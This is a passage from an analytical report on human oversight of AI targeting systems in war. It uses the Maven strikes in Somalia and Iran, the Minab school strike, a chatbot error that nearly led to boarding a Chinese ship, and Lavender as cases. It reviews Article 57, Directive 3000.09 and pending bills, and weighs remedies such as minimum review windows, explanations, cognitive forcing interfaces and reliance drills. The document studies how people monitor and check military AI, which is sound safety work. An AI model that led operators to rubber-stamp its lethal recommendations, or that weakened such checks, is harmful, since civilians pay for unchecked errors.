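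Rechecking the evidence was also more likely to reveal the error in the case of the ship. At Minab, the official record itself was wrong, so rereading it would have confirmed the mistake. In the ship case, the chatbot had misinterpreted its source material, and officials could find the error by returning to that material, but only because somebody had kept it and they had access to it.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The term fits the analyst if the manifest or other available material contradicted the chatbot, as the later discovery suggests. It fits the people who received the report less well, because they may not have known that a chatbot was involved. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a former air force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. Schneider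 thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

All the known details come from four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the account is accurate, it disproves the strongest version of the argument that operators confirm too readily, in which nobody halts an operation once it is under way. Like the story of Petrov's false alarm, it does not show how often halts succeed.

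### Maven's first years in Somalia

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published in November 2026 by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, covers a longer period and many more strikes. It examines Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017, and compares the strikes that Airwars attributed to American forces in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the totals, from which the deaths per strike below are calculated.

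| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike account for the other 19. This fits Shereshevsky's concern about the number of targets that AI can generate.

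The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians is weaker. The shares are one in seven of the earlier strikes (about nine) and one in five of the later ones (about 31), a difference of about six percentage points. If the strikes were independent, the standard error of that difference would be more than five points, so chance could easily explain it.

The study also can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of other changes. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The administration relaxed rules there that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. It also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without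 AI.

A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so according to The Intercept it is close to impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The figures don't show whether Maven made strikes safer or more dangerous, or what operators did when the software was wrong.

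The early software was unreliable in some places. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the first models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from there. It is also unclear whether "accuracy" means the share of real objects that the software found or the share of its detections that were correct. An operator would need to know the share of detections that were correct to decide how many to reject.

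Shabibi also describes a case in Syria where Maven apparently detected a real vehicle that human observers had missed. This was during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat lost an arm, and two of his friends died. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim of harm.

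If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and people wrongly treated it as a threat. They had much less time than at Minab, because special forces were raiding a compound about 300 metres away. Checking the detection would only have confirmed that a vehicle was there. The commander needed to know who was in it, which the software could not determine. Even much better detection might therefore not prevent this kind of mistake.

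### The figures nobody has published

Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published an override rate for Maven, or figures on how long operators spend on each recommendation. Press figures are not a reliable substitute. The Decoder writes that AI suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, and Keating writes that American forces struck 1,000. These figures would mean that operators rejected almost nothing only if both were exact and referred to the same targets. Both are round, and one may be a loose version of the other. The strike total could also include targets that planners had chosen without AI.

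One disaster is known among 1,000 strikes, but the error rate may be higher than 0.1%. The school attracted attention because so many children died there. A strike on an empty warehouse that the navy had abandoned years earlier would also be an error, but perhaps nobody outside the military would notice. CNN's sources said that many lesser targets had old records, so Minab may not have been the only mistake of this kind.

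The military's usual reviews could provide part of the missing information. After a notable strike, analysts normally carry out a three-stage damage assessment, examining all the relevant intelligence in the third stage. Cohen reports that the third stage had not begun for Minab by early July. One American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Other sources said analysts could have done both, and that Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still planning strikes could have learned from them.

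Even a full account of Minab would cover only one strike. The missing records are mostly of the same kinds as those missing for Gaza. Central Command could publish totals for Maven without naming any sites.

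## What the law and military rules require of the person who approves

The Israeli military and Central Command can change their own review procedures but not the laws of war, which bind them whatever software they use. The main provision on checking targets is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

### The duty to verify a target

Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. An attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. In the truck example, the analyst must look for signs that the truck is an ordinary farm vehicle, and the pilot must turn back on seeing that it is carrying hay.

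Britain and several other states declared on joining the treaty that "feasible" means "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The time available is one of those circumstances. A Patriot crew with a missile seconds away can verify far less than staff planning to bomb a depot tomorrow.

The feasibility test differs from the decision rule for checking, which allows an operator to skip a check if errors are rare enough. A low error rate does not make a check less practicable, so an officer who knows that nine in ten of Lavender's names are right must still look at the intelligence on a particular man if there is time. But because the definition of "feasible" includes military considerations, a commander could argue that a check was not feasible if it would have let a launcher escape.

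The Protocol also requires attackers who are in doubt to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a school or house is not in military use. It does not specify how much doubt is enough, so lawyers can disagree about whether a one-in-ten chance of error counts.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. So the treaty doesn't bind American or Israeli forces, whose use of AI has caused most of the controversy. But customary law, which develops from the consistent practice of states, binds all of them. It contains similar duties to verify targets and to cancel or suspend unlawful attacks, as Brian Hudson (2026) notes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*.

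### When a commander causes the shortage of time

If a commander gives an analyst 180 names to review in an hour, the analyst has 20 seconds for each, and little more than a glance is feasible. But the commander could have assigned more analysts, extended the deadline or shortened the list.

Article 57 applies to this commander too, because it covers those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them. It also requires constant care for civilians throughout military operations, not only during attacks. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It called the duty to verify targets high but not absolute. It said commanders had to set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets, but had some discretion in how they used their resources.

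On that reading, a commander can't rely on a shortage of time that better planning would have prevented at a tolerable military loss. Israel's commanders could fairly claim a shortage while militants were still inside the country, but that claim weakens with each week in which they could have trained or moved analysts. The American commanders who struck Minab had even less excuse, because their own side chose the day the war began. The opposing argument is that "feasible" is defined by the circumstances at the time, and the shortage was real by then, whoever caused it. That may protect the analyst, but it would be a strange defence for whoever created the shortage.

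A warning that intelligence is out of date may not trigger the duty to cancel an attack, because it does not make it apparent that a building is a school. But it affects the duty to verify, because commanders then know which check is missing. If commanders bypassed such warnings before the Minab strike, as CNN's sources say, they would find it hard to argue that they had done everything feasible.

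Holding anyone personally responsible is harder. The same committee recommended no charges over the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because the aircrew had been given the wrong target and senior leaders had relied on another agency's mistaken information. War crimes charges for attacking civilians also usually require proof of intent or at least recklessness. A merely careless approval can therefore breach Article 57 without exposing the approver to a war crimes prosecution.

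### A directive about weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on human control is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't define that phrase. According to the summary in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, from the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, it also sets requirements for testing and for people's ability to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision and a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that the directive bans no particular weapon.

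Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, object that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not the software that recommends targets. They think officials have neglected this software on the assumption that it leaves human judgement intact. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates entered by people raises no autonomy problem under the directive, even if they copied the coordinates from a machine's list without checking them.

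Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, write that the directive requires human involvement in all engagements by AI-based systems, whereas ARI argues that a force could comply by automating the response to a recommendation, with no human approval. The two readings are closer than they look, because Annett and Giordano count designing a system, authorising its use and monitoring it as human involvement, none of which requires a person to examine each target.

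Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision-support systems. They want the Pentagon to:

- name one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force
- have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting
- keep logs and readable records of the system's reasoning
- conduct legal reviews of these systems as a means or method of warfare.

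The review requirement would need many people, but not an impossible number. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official stated under oath in June 2026 that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. If each target had four stages of review and each stage took twenty minutes, the reviews would take about 2,670 hours. Completing them within the same 96 hours would require 28 posts staffed around the clock, or 84 people on eight-hour shifts. However, the proposal sets no minimum time, so a force could also claim to comply by conducting four very brief reviews.

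If the analyst is held accountable, fear of blame may lead to too many halts or too few, depending on what superiors punish. Holding the commander who sets the pace accountable gives that commander a reason to allow time for checks.

### The rewrite and the bills in Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The criticisms described here concern the 2023 version. In his memorandum, Trump also told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment while "maintaining rigorous oversight", but he did not specify who would conduct that oversight, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*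 (2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary of defence to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement.

By then both armed services committees had addressed the subject in their drafts of the annual defence bill. The House committee approved its draft on 5 June, the day Trump signed the memorandum, and the Senate committee finished its own on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the Senate committee's text would write the phrase about appropriate human judgement into law and add requirements to it. People would have to be able to intervene in or stop a system, and systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses, and the record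 of near misses would fill a gap left by accident inquiries. But the testing office that the bill relies on faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

The House committee's text is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon, according to Liang. But it directly addresses the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways identified on decision-support systems. It would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about the use of force, including target development and engagement recommendations. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, defence analyst Bryan Clark called this a "big change". CSIS goes further and argues that regulations should treat target-selection software as part of a weapon system.

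The House passed its bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers. The provisions above are from the June drafts, which the negotiators may have changed.

Just Security compared six of the separate bills that senators introduced and found that none fully defines meaningful human control or settles how much time and information operators need. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs for extra human review, which resembles the policy of checking only doubtful recommendations. This would help most if the software reliably flagged its own uncertainty. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that AI systems used in applying force make errors no more often than trained people do. Just Security reports that Maven allowed American forces to process ten times as many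 targets in a day. Even at a constant error rate of, say, 1%, going from 100 targets a day to 1,000 would raise the number of daily errors from one to ten.

Even clear rules need enforcement. In October, Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that a congressional watchdog had found Pentagon AI projects that did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal that the Senate measure might preserve the appearance of human control while actual control weakened.

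According to Oliverio, witnesses before Congress on 16 September also said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, and critics at the hearing warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. This was probably the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses there came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. These warnings aren't new evidence of how often operators confirm without checking.

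### International commitments

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. Under one clause, states should train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits, make informed judgements and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

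The declaration is not legally binding, and training is a doubtful remedy because the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that it does not prevent automation bias. Training also can't give reviewers more time, so an officer who understands automation bias but has 180 names to review in an hour will still confirm most of them with little more than a glance.

States have also discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Their group of experts works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. Its mandate called for a report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. The group's 2025 draft text would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but it describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention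 in those tasks. A treaty with that wording would not cover an analyst who approves a strike on a target from a machine's list.

### A minimum of five seconds

None of these rules sets a time for the operator's decision. ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting engagement. The services could set longer minimums, for example in areas where many civilians live. Commanders could waive the rule when operations required it, and defences against incoming munitions would be exempt.

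ARI bases the figure mainly on studies of drivers who take back control from a self-driving car. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't form even a basic understanding of the situation, and extra time continues to help considerably up to about seven seconds. ARI also cites research on combat identification, in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse.

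The driving studies are reasonable evidence against giving people less than three seconds, but a driver can see the danger through the windscreen. In ARI's example, a naval officer receives a recommendation, with 94% confidence, to attack a boat. She has no time to ask whether the radio signal came from that boat or whether the training data included its type of hull, and five seconds would not be enough to answer either question. In that time she might recognize an obvious ferry, but only if the screen showed a picture of the boat.

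A five-second look can still be worthwhile because it causes so little delay. In the earlier truck example, a one-minute look had a delay loss of 0.5 units, so a five-second look would lose about 0.04. If the analyst never wrongly rejected a real launcher, a look that caught only one error in 250 would still be worthwhile. But if haste led the analyst to reject one correct recommendation in twenty, the look would have to catch more than about 9% of errors to be worthwhile.

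A minimum wait also doesn't make the operator examine the recommendation. An operator can already wait under approval by consent, and may spend the five seconds reading the next entry. The rule matters more under approval by veto, where it guarantees at least a brief chance to stop the machine. ARI's April 2026 report words the proposal more narrowly, as a minimum window "before autonomous lethal engagement", which might not cover people reviewing a list of targets.

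| Case | Time available or taken | Likely effect of a five-second minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About one minute, or under ten seconds | None, if the exemption for incoming munitions applied, because the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Very short once the launchers were ready | Possibly a chance to cancel, but the computer had again reported a missile |
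| Lavender, according to B. | About 20 seconds to confirm each name | None |
| The school in Minab | At least some time between the warnings and the war | None |

ARI uses the Tornado case to support the rule but concedes that five seconds might not have prevented the shootdown. The exemption is a bigger problem because it depends on what the target is, which the computer got wrong in both Patriot cases.

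The usual objection is that an enemy without such a rule would act faster. ARI replies that Aegis and Patriot crews already have a few seconds to intervene, and that exemptions and waivers cover the cases where any delay would be dangerous. This reply is convincing for planned strikes, because even 1,000 such waits, one after another, would take only 83 minutes. The objection is stronger when two ships or two groups of drones are shooting at each other. Commanders would probably waive the rule in such fights, where the tempo is highest and people have the least chance to check. Requiring commanders to record each waiver would at least show how often they did so.

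### A pause after grave harm

Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the system's role. The idea comes from software engineering, where a team with an "error budget" stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. The Red Cross has similarly recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legal compliance.

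This would make suspension, the broadest kind of halt, automatic. Nobody would have to decide during a war that a useful system had become too unreliable, and no analyst would have to defy a commander. It could also prevent repeated errors with a shared cause. After Minab, for example, commanders could have stopped using Maven to recommend buildings with old records until somebody updated the records.

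Deciding what counts as a comparable mission is difficult. Hudson reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If "comparable" meant every planned strike, one disaster could halt much of the campaign. Limiting the pause to strikes on buildings whose records were several years old would disrupt far fewer missions and still address the fault. But a narrow pause requires some idea of the cause, which the review may take weeks to find. The rule could begin with a broad pause and narrow it as investigators learned more.

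A trigger based on a single incident also differs from a true error budget, which depends on a rate of failure. A system that caused one grave incident in every 5,000 strikes would trigger between two and three pauses, on average, over 13,500 strikes. A system ten times worse would trigger only one, on average, if a force used it for 500 strikes. The better system would have harmed more civilians in total, which is a reason to examine how a force uses it, even if pausing it more often seems unfair.

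An enemy could also exploit the rule by placing weapons beside a school or faking evidence of a massacre to make American forces suspend a system. Requiring independent confirmation of the harm would make fakery less likely to succeed, but it would also delay the pause. Forces could keep firing while a system was suspended, with staff choosing targets by older, slower methods, but only if enough trained people remained. If Maven really lets 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000, a force that has dismissed the other 1,980 will lose most of its targeting capacity during any pause.

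## Ways to make halting cheaper, and the evidence that they work

A pause after grave harm comes too late for the people who have already died. Armed forces can also make it easier for operators to stop a wrong strike before it happens. By the rule set out earlier, a check is worthwhile when the odds that a recommendation is wrong exceed

(*D* + *fM*)/(*dL*)

*D* is the loss from delay, *d* is the chance that a check catches an error, *L* is the harm of a wrong strike, *f* is the chance of wrongly rejecting a correct recommendation, and *M* is the loss if that happens. Measures that lower *D* or *f*, or raise *d*, make more checks worthwhile. Other measures protect operators, who may skip a worthwhile check because they fear a superior.

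### Saving time without skipping the check

Staff can check a bridge or an ammunition depot weeks before a war, when a delay does almost no harm. At twenty minutes a target, two analysts working eight-hour days would check 1,000 targets in 21 days. But the results go out of date. The school in Minab once shared a compound with the naval base, so an early check could have correctly identified the site as military. Staff therefore have to repeat the checks, and Central Command has tightened its procedures for doing so. Checking in advance is also impossible for a target like the truck, which nobody knew about until a drone filmed it.

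A second analyst could check the truck while the strike force prepares. Suppose a full check takes twenty minutes and the aircraft needs fifteen to get into position. If the analyst starts when the aircraft sets off, the check delays the strike by only five minutes. In the example where the truck may well leave, the delay cost was 10 units. If that cost is proportional to time, it falls to 2.5, and the probability of error needed to justify a check falls from 0.22 to 0.07. The probability of error was 0.11, so the check becomes worthwhile.

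A second analyst's check works only if the aircraft has to wait for it. If the aircraft may attack as soon as it is in position, the analyst can only veto the attack, and a check that takes too long will not stop it. The second analyst also needs different evidence from the first, or both may make the same mistake, as two Patriot batteries reportedly did in 2003.

Sending the aircraft early is an example of a reversible first step. Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship when military aircraft were already in the air, so a force can start an operation without having to finish it. But the step must actually be reversible, and the 2003 order to ready the Patriot launchers was not. Starting early may also create pressure to continue, because recalling an aircraft from above its target attracts more attention than never sending it.

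The case for these three measures comes from arithmetic and individual incidents, which can't show how well a busy targeting staff would use the extra time.

### Explanations and stated confidence

An analyst who can see why the software listed the truck might notice when the reasoning is bad. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this idea with 131 students, who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had up to 25 seconds to accept or reject advice that was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the screen also showed how the program had calculated its scores and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account, so a missing symbol or a wrong number could reveal a mistake in the advice.

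This explanation helped the students accept correct recommendations, which they did about 91% of the time with it and 86% without it. They also reached correct decisions about a second faster. They rejected about 73% of the wrong recommendations with the explanation and 72% without it. In the rule, *f* therefore fell from 0.14 to 0.09, while *d* hardly changed. If these rates applied to the truck that will probably stay, the threshold for checking would fall from about 0.066 to 0.052.

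About half of the students also saw a confidence label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60% of the time. Overall, the labels made no difference to how much wrong advice the students rejected, but they rejected 74% of the wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident" and only 64% of the wrong advice labelled "highly confident". This is worrying for targeting, because a good decoy is meant to make the system wrong with high confidence.

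The students had to judge every mission, but the labels might be more useful to a staff that can't check everything. A commander could use them to decide which recommendations get a full check. In this experiment, the half of the recommendations with lower confidence contained 80% of the errors.

Other experiments on explanation have had mixed results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes studies in which people rejected more wrong advice when they knew more about how the system worked. Gegoff and colleagues note that such information usually improves the use of advice, but some studies found no benefit or a bias towards agreeing. Bhaskara and colleagues ran one of these studies. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people in it who were given more explanation rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse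 at telling good advice from bad. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, more explanation also failed to offset the harm from time pressure.

The disagreement may arise partly because some explanations make an answer easier to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, and can otherwise increase it. For example, an explanation that put a picture of the truck beside one of a real launcher would let the analyst compare them.

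Designers have tried giving operators more control over the display and removing the recommendation. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose how much explanation to see were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that participants seemed to study the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but that the information improved their decisions only when they had one. An analyst who receives the evidence without the software's conclusion may therefore make worse decisions despite studying the evidence more closely.

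Telling operators how often a system errs has had modest effects. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people looked for mines in sonar images with a program that marked suspected mines. The program had two settings, one that produced more false alarms and one that missed more mines. People who knew which setting was on trusted the program more, and their readiness to report a mine varied less between settings, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects.

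The experimenters gave these people false-alarm rates of 12% and 24%, meaning the share of mine-free images that were wrongly marked. It is more useful for an operator to know the share of marks that were wrong, which was about 13% at one setting and 21% at the other.

Screens can also show the age and source of the data. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike, so a stricter design would hold a strike on any building with an old record until somebody attached a recent image. In the case of the Chinese ship, a label saying a chatbot had produced the claim might have led readers to check the original material sooner.

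### Judging before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interfaces meant to make people think before they accept advice. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested what to replace. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting thirty seconds, or clicking a button.

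| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing interfaces reduced misplaced trust but did not remove it, since people without any AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. The interfaces also seem to have led people to reject some good advice. A rough estimate based on the nearly identical overall scores is that, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 67% with a forcing interface.

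Whether the forcing interface helps overall depends on how often the system errs. With the truck example's losses of 100 for a wrong strike and 20 for a missed launcher, following wrong advice 16 percentage points less often outweighs rejecting good advice 5 points more often only if more than about 6% of recommendations are wrong. Below that, the interface does more harm than good, even before counting the time it takes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of European Union rules, similarly warns that measures against automation bias can lead people to discount a system's output too much.

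The three forcing interfaces did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than waiting. A thirty-second wait on each of 1,000 recommendations would add about eight hours of work. That is a small burden for planned strikes, but a crew with a missile approaching can't wait thirty seconds. People may also resist such designs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

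*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested in two experiments whether it matters if people make a judgment before or after seeing an AI's advice. In the first experiment, 150 people judged the defendants in three criminal cases from witness testimony. In the third case, a supposed AI system contradicted the testimony. People who saw its wrong assessment first gave less accurate verdicts than people who judged first. Some of this advantage was inevitable, because those who judged first gave their verdicts before the wrong advice could influence them. For a strike, it matters more whether they then confirmed the AI's assessment anyway.

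A targeting screen could use the same order by showing the truck's image before the software's classification. An analyst who would have studied the image anyway would lose hardly any time. However, the analyst would still have a hint, because the software had singled out this vehicle. Mixing in unflagged vehicles would weaken the hint but give the analyst more images to look at.

### Making it safer to say no

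A better display doesn't help an analyst who notices a mistake but is afraid to report it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people can supervise a system effectively only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. Displays mainly improve knowledge, so a better one doesn't give an analyst the power to change the outcome if the commander routinely ignores objections.

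One remedy is protected rejection, a rule that superiors may not punish an operator for rejecting or holding a recommendation in good faith, even if the target turns out to be real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. Such a rule could therefore plausibly change behaviour, but this finding doesn't show by how much. Operators may also reject too many recommendations if they face no blame for rejecting good ones but severe blame for wrong strikes.

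Recording rejections would show commanders what operators object to. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) recommends this. The study examines AI agents, which pursue assigned goals, choose their own tools and may retain information from one task to the next. In one scenario, an agent constantly reassigns tasks as the condition of military units changes. The amount each officer must monitor then depends on how much the agent produces, not on how many officers there are, so officers have the least time to intervene when the tempo is highest.

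Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable, but also when approval becomes routine. They call it essential to measure how often operators reject recommendations and to record why. They do not test whether this improves supervision. Testing it would require experiments with people, which their review of 240 testing practices did not cover, and a stable measure of the system's performance, which is hard to get for agents that change in use.

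In a civilian setting, Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a program that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. These figures could reflect rubber-stamping but don't establish it, because the 3.2% covers all ratings and an official might reasonably treat an 18% risk as high. Written reasons would help to show whether officials had considered this or had accepted the rating without thought.

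Recording a rejection should take no more effort than recording a confirmation. If an analyst must write a paragraph to reject the system's recommendation about the truck but only click to confirm it, the paperwork discourages halting. Commanders could require one short line for either choice, or ask for reasons for a random sample of confirmations. Repeated rejections for the same reason could also justify suspending the system. For example, four rejections in one morning that all mention hay wagons point to a common fault, even if four different analysts wrote them.

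Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes reporting where AI-assisted choices worked as well as where they failed, and having independent boards investigate every AI-related failure. Reports on successes would fill a gap in the accident record, but the article includes no test of either measure.

### Planting errors to see who notices

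In a reliance drill, investigators deliberately insert errors into an AI system's advice to see whether people notice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. The investigators decide what kind of error to insert, assess the danger, run the drill, look for any harm it caused, and help people who missed the errors. The paper advises starting with a simple warning and moving to training or changes in procedure if the problem continues.

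Hunter and colleagues' military example is a command post where an AI system analyses satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance to warn operators of threats. The planted errors would range from slightly overemphasising a harmless signal to mistakes that could kill people. Operators would have to find them by comparing the system's conclusions with other data. The drills would take place only in training, because a planted error in a real operation could cause a strike. They could be long, to match the sustained attention the work demands. If many operators missed the same errors, the force might introduce a checklist.

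Investigators can use planted errors to measure how often operators catch wrong recommendations, which an override rate can't show. In the earlier example, three imaginary units each rejected 20 of 1,000 recommendations. Suppose investigators mix another 50 into each unit's list, all of them wrong and exactly as hard to spot as the real errors.

| Unit | Real errors | Real errors caught | Override rate before planting | Planted errors caught |
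|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 2% | 50 of 50 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 2% | 10 of 50 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 2% | 0 of 50 |

Unit B has a catch rate of 20%, which its override rate alone cannot show. Its commander can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors the system made. If operators catch 20% of errors and rejected 20 real recommendations, the system probably made no more than about 100 errors, and fewer if some of the rejected recommendations were correct. With only 50 planted errors, however, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 33% through chance alone. At 11%, the system could have made about 180 real errors.

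Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance, but they did not run it. The closest evidence comes from airports, which insert images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such images shown to 728 security officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers whose detection rate for the inserted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

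Performance on planted errors can therefore predict performance on real ones, at least in this job. Planting errors may also keep people alert. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and airports plant threats partly so that they appear more often. A targeting analyst who has seen a long run of correct recommendations has a similar problem, and drills would add occasional mistakes to find. But the study does not show that drills help people resist a machine's advice, because the airport officers searched the bags themselves, without automated explosive detection.

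A fair personal score requires many planted errors. Using the airport data, Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per officer were enough for a rough comparison between officers, but that decisions affecting someone's job needed more. If one in every 21 recommendations contained a planted error, an analyst who spent twenty minutes on each recommendation would take about 88 eight-hour shifts to see 100 planted errors. Drills could assess a whole unit much sooner.

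Planted errors are not always realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), officers rated how natural the planted images looked, and Buser and colleagues report that about a third appeared unrealistic. Officers also found planted items more often than real ones. A military drill could likewise overstate how often operators catch real errors, especially if they know they are in training. The drill should also include recommendations that investigators have established are correct, because a unit could catch all 50 planted errors by rejecting everything.

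An operator who misses an AI's error hasn't necessarily trusted the AI too much. Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. The West Point cadets would probably have misidentified many of the aircraft without advice. To tell poor skill from over-reliance, investigators would have to give some operators the same material without the AI's recommendation.

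### Moving control to earlier stages

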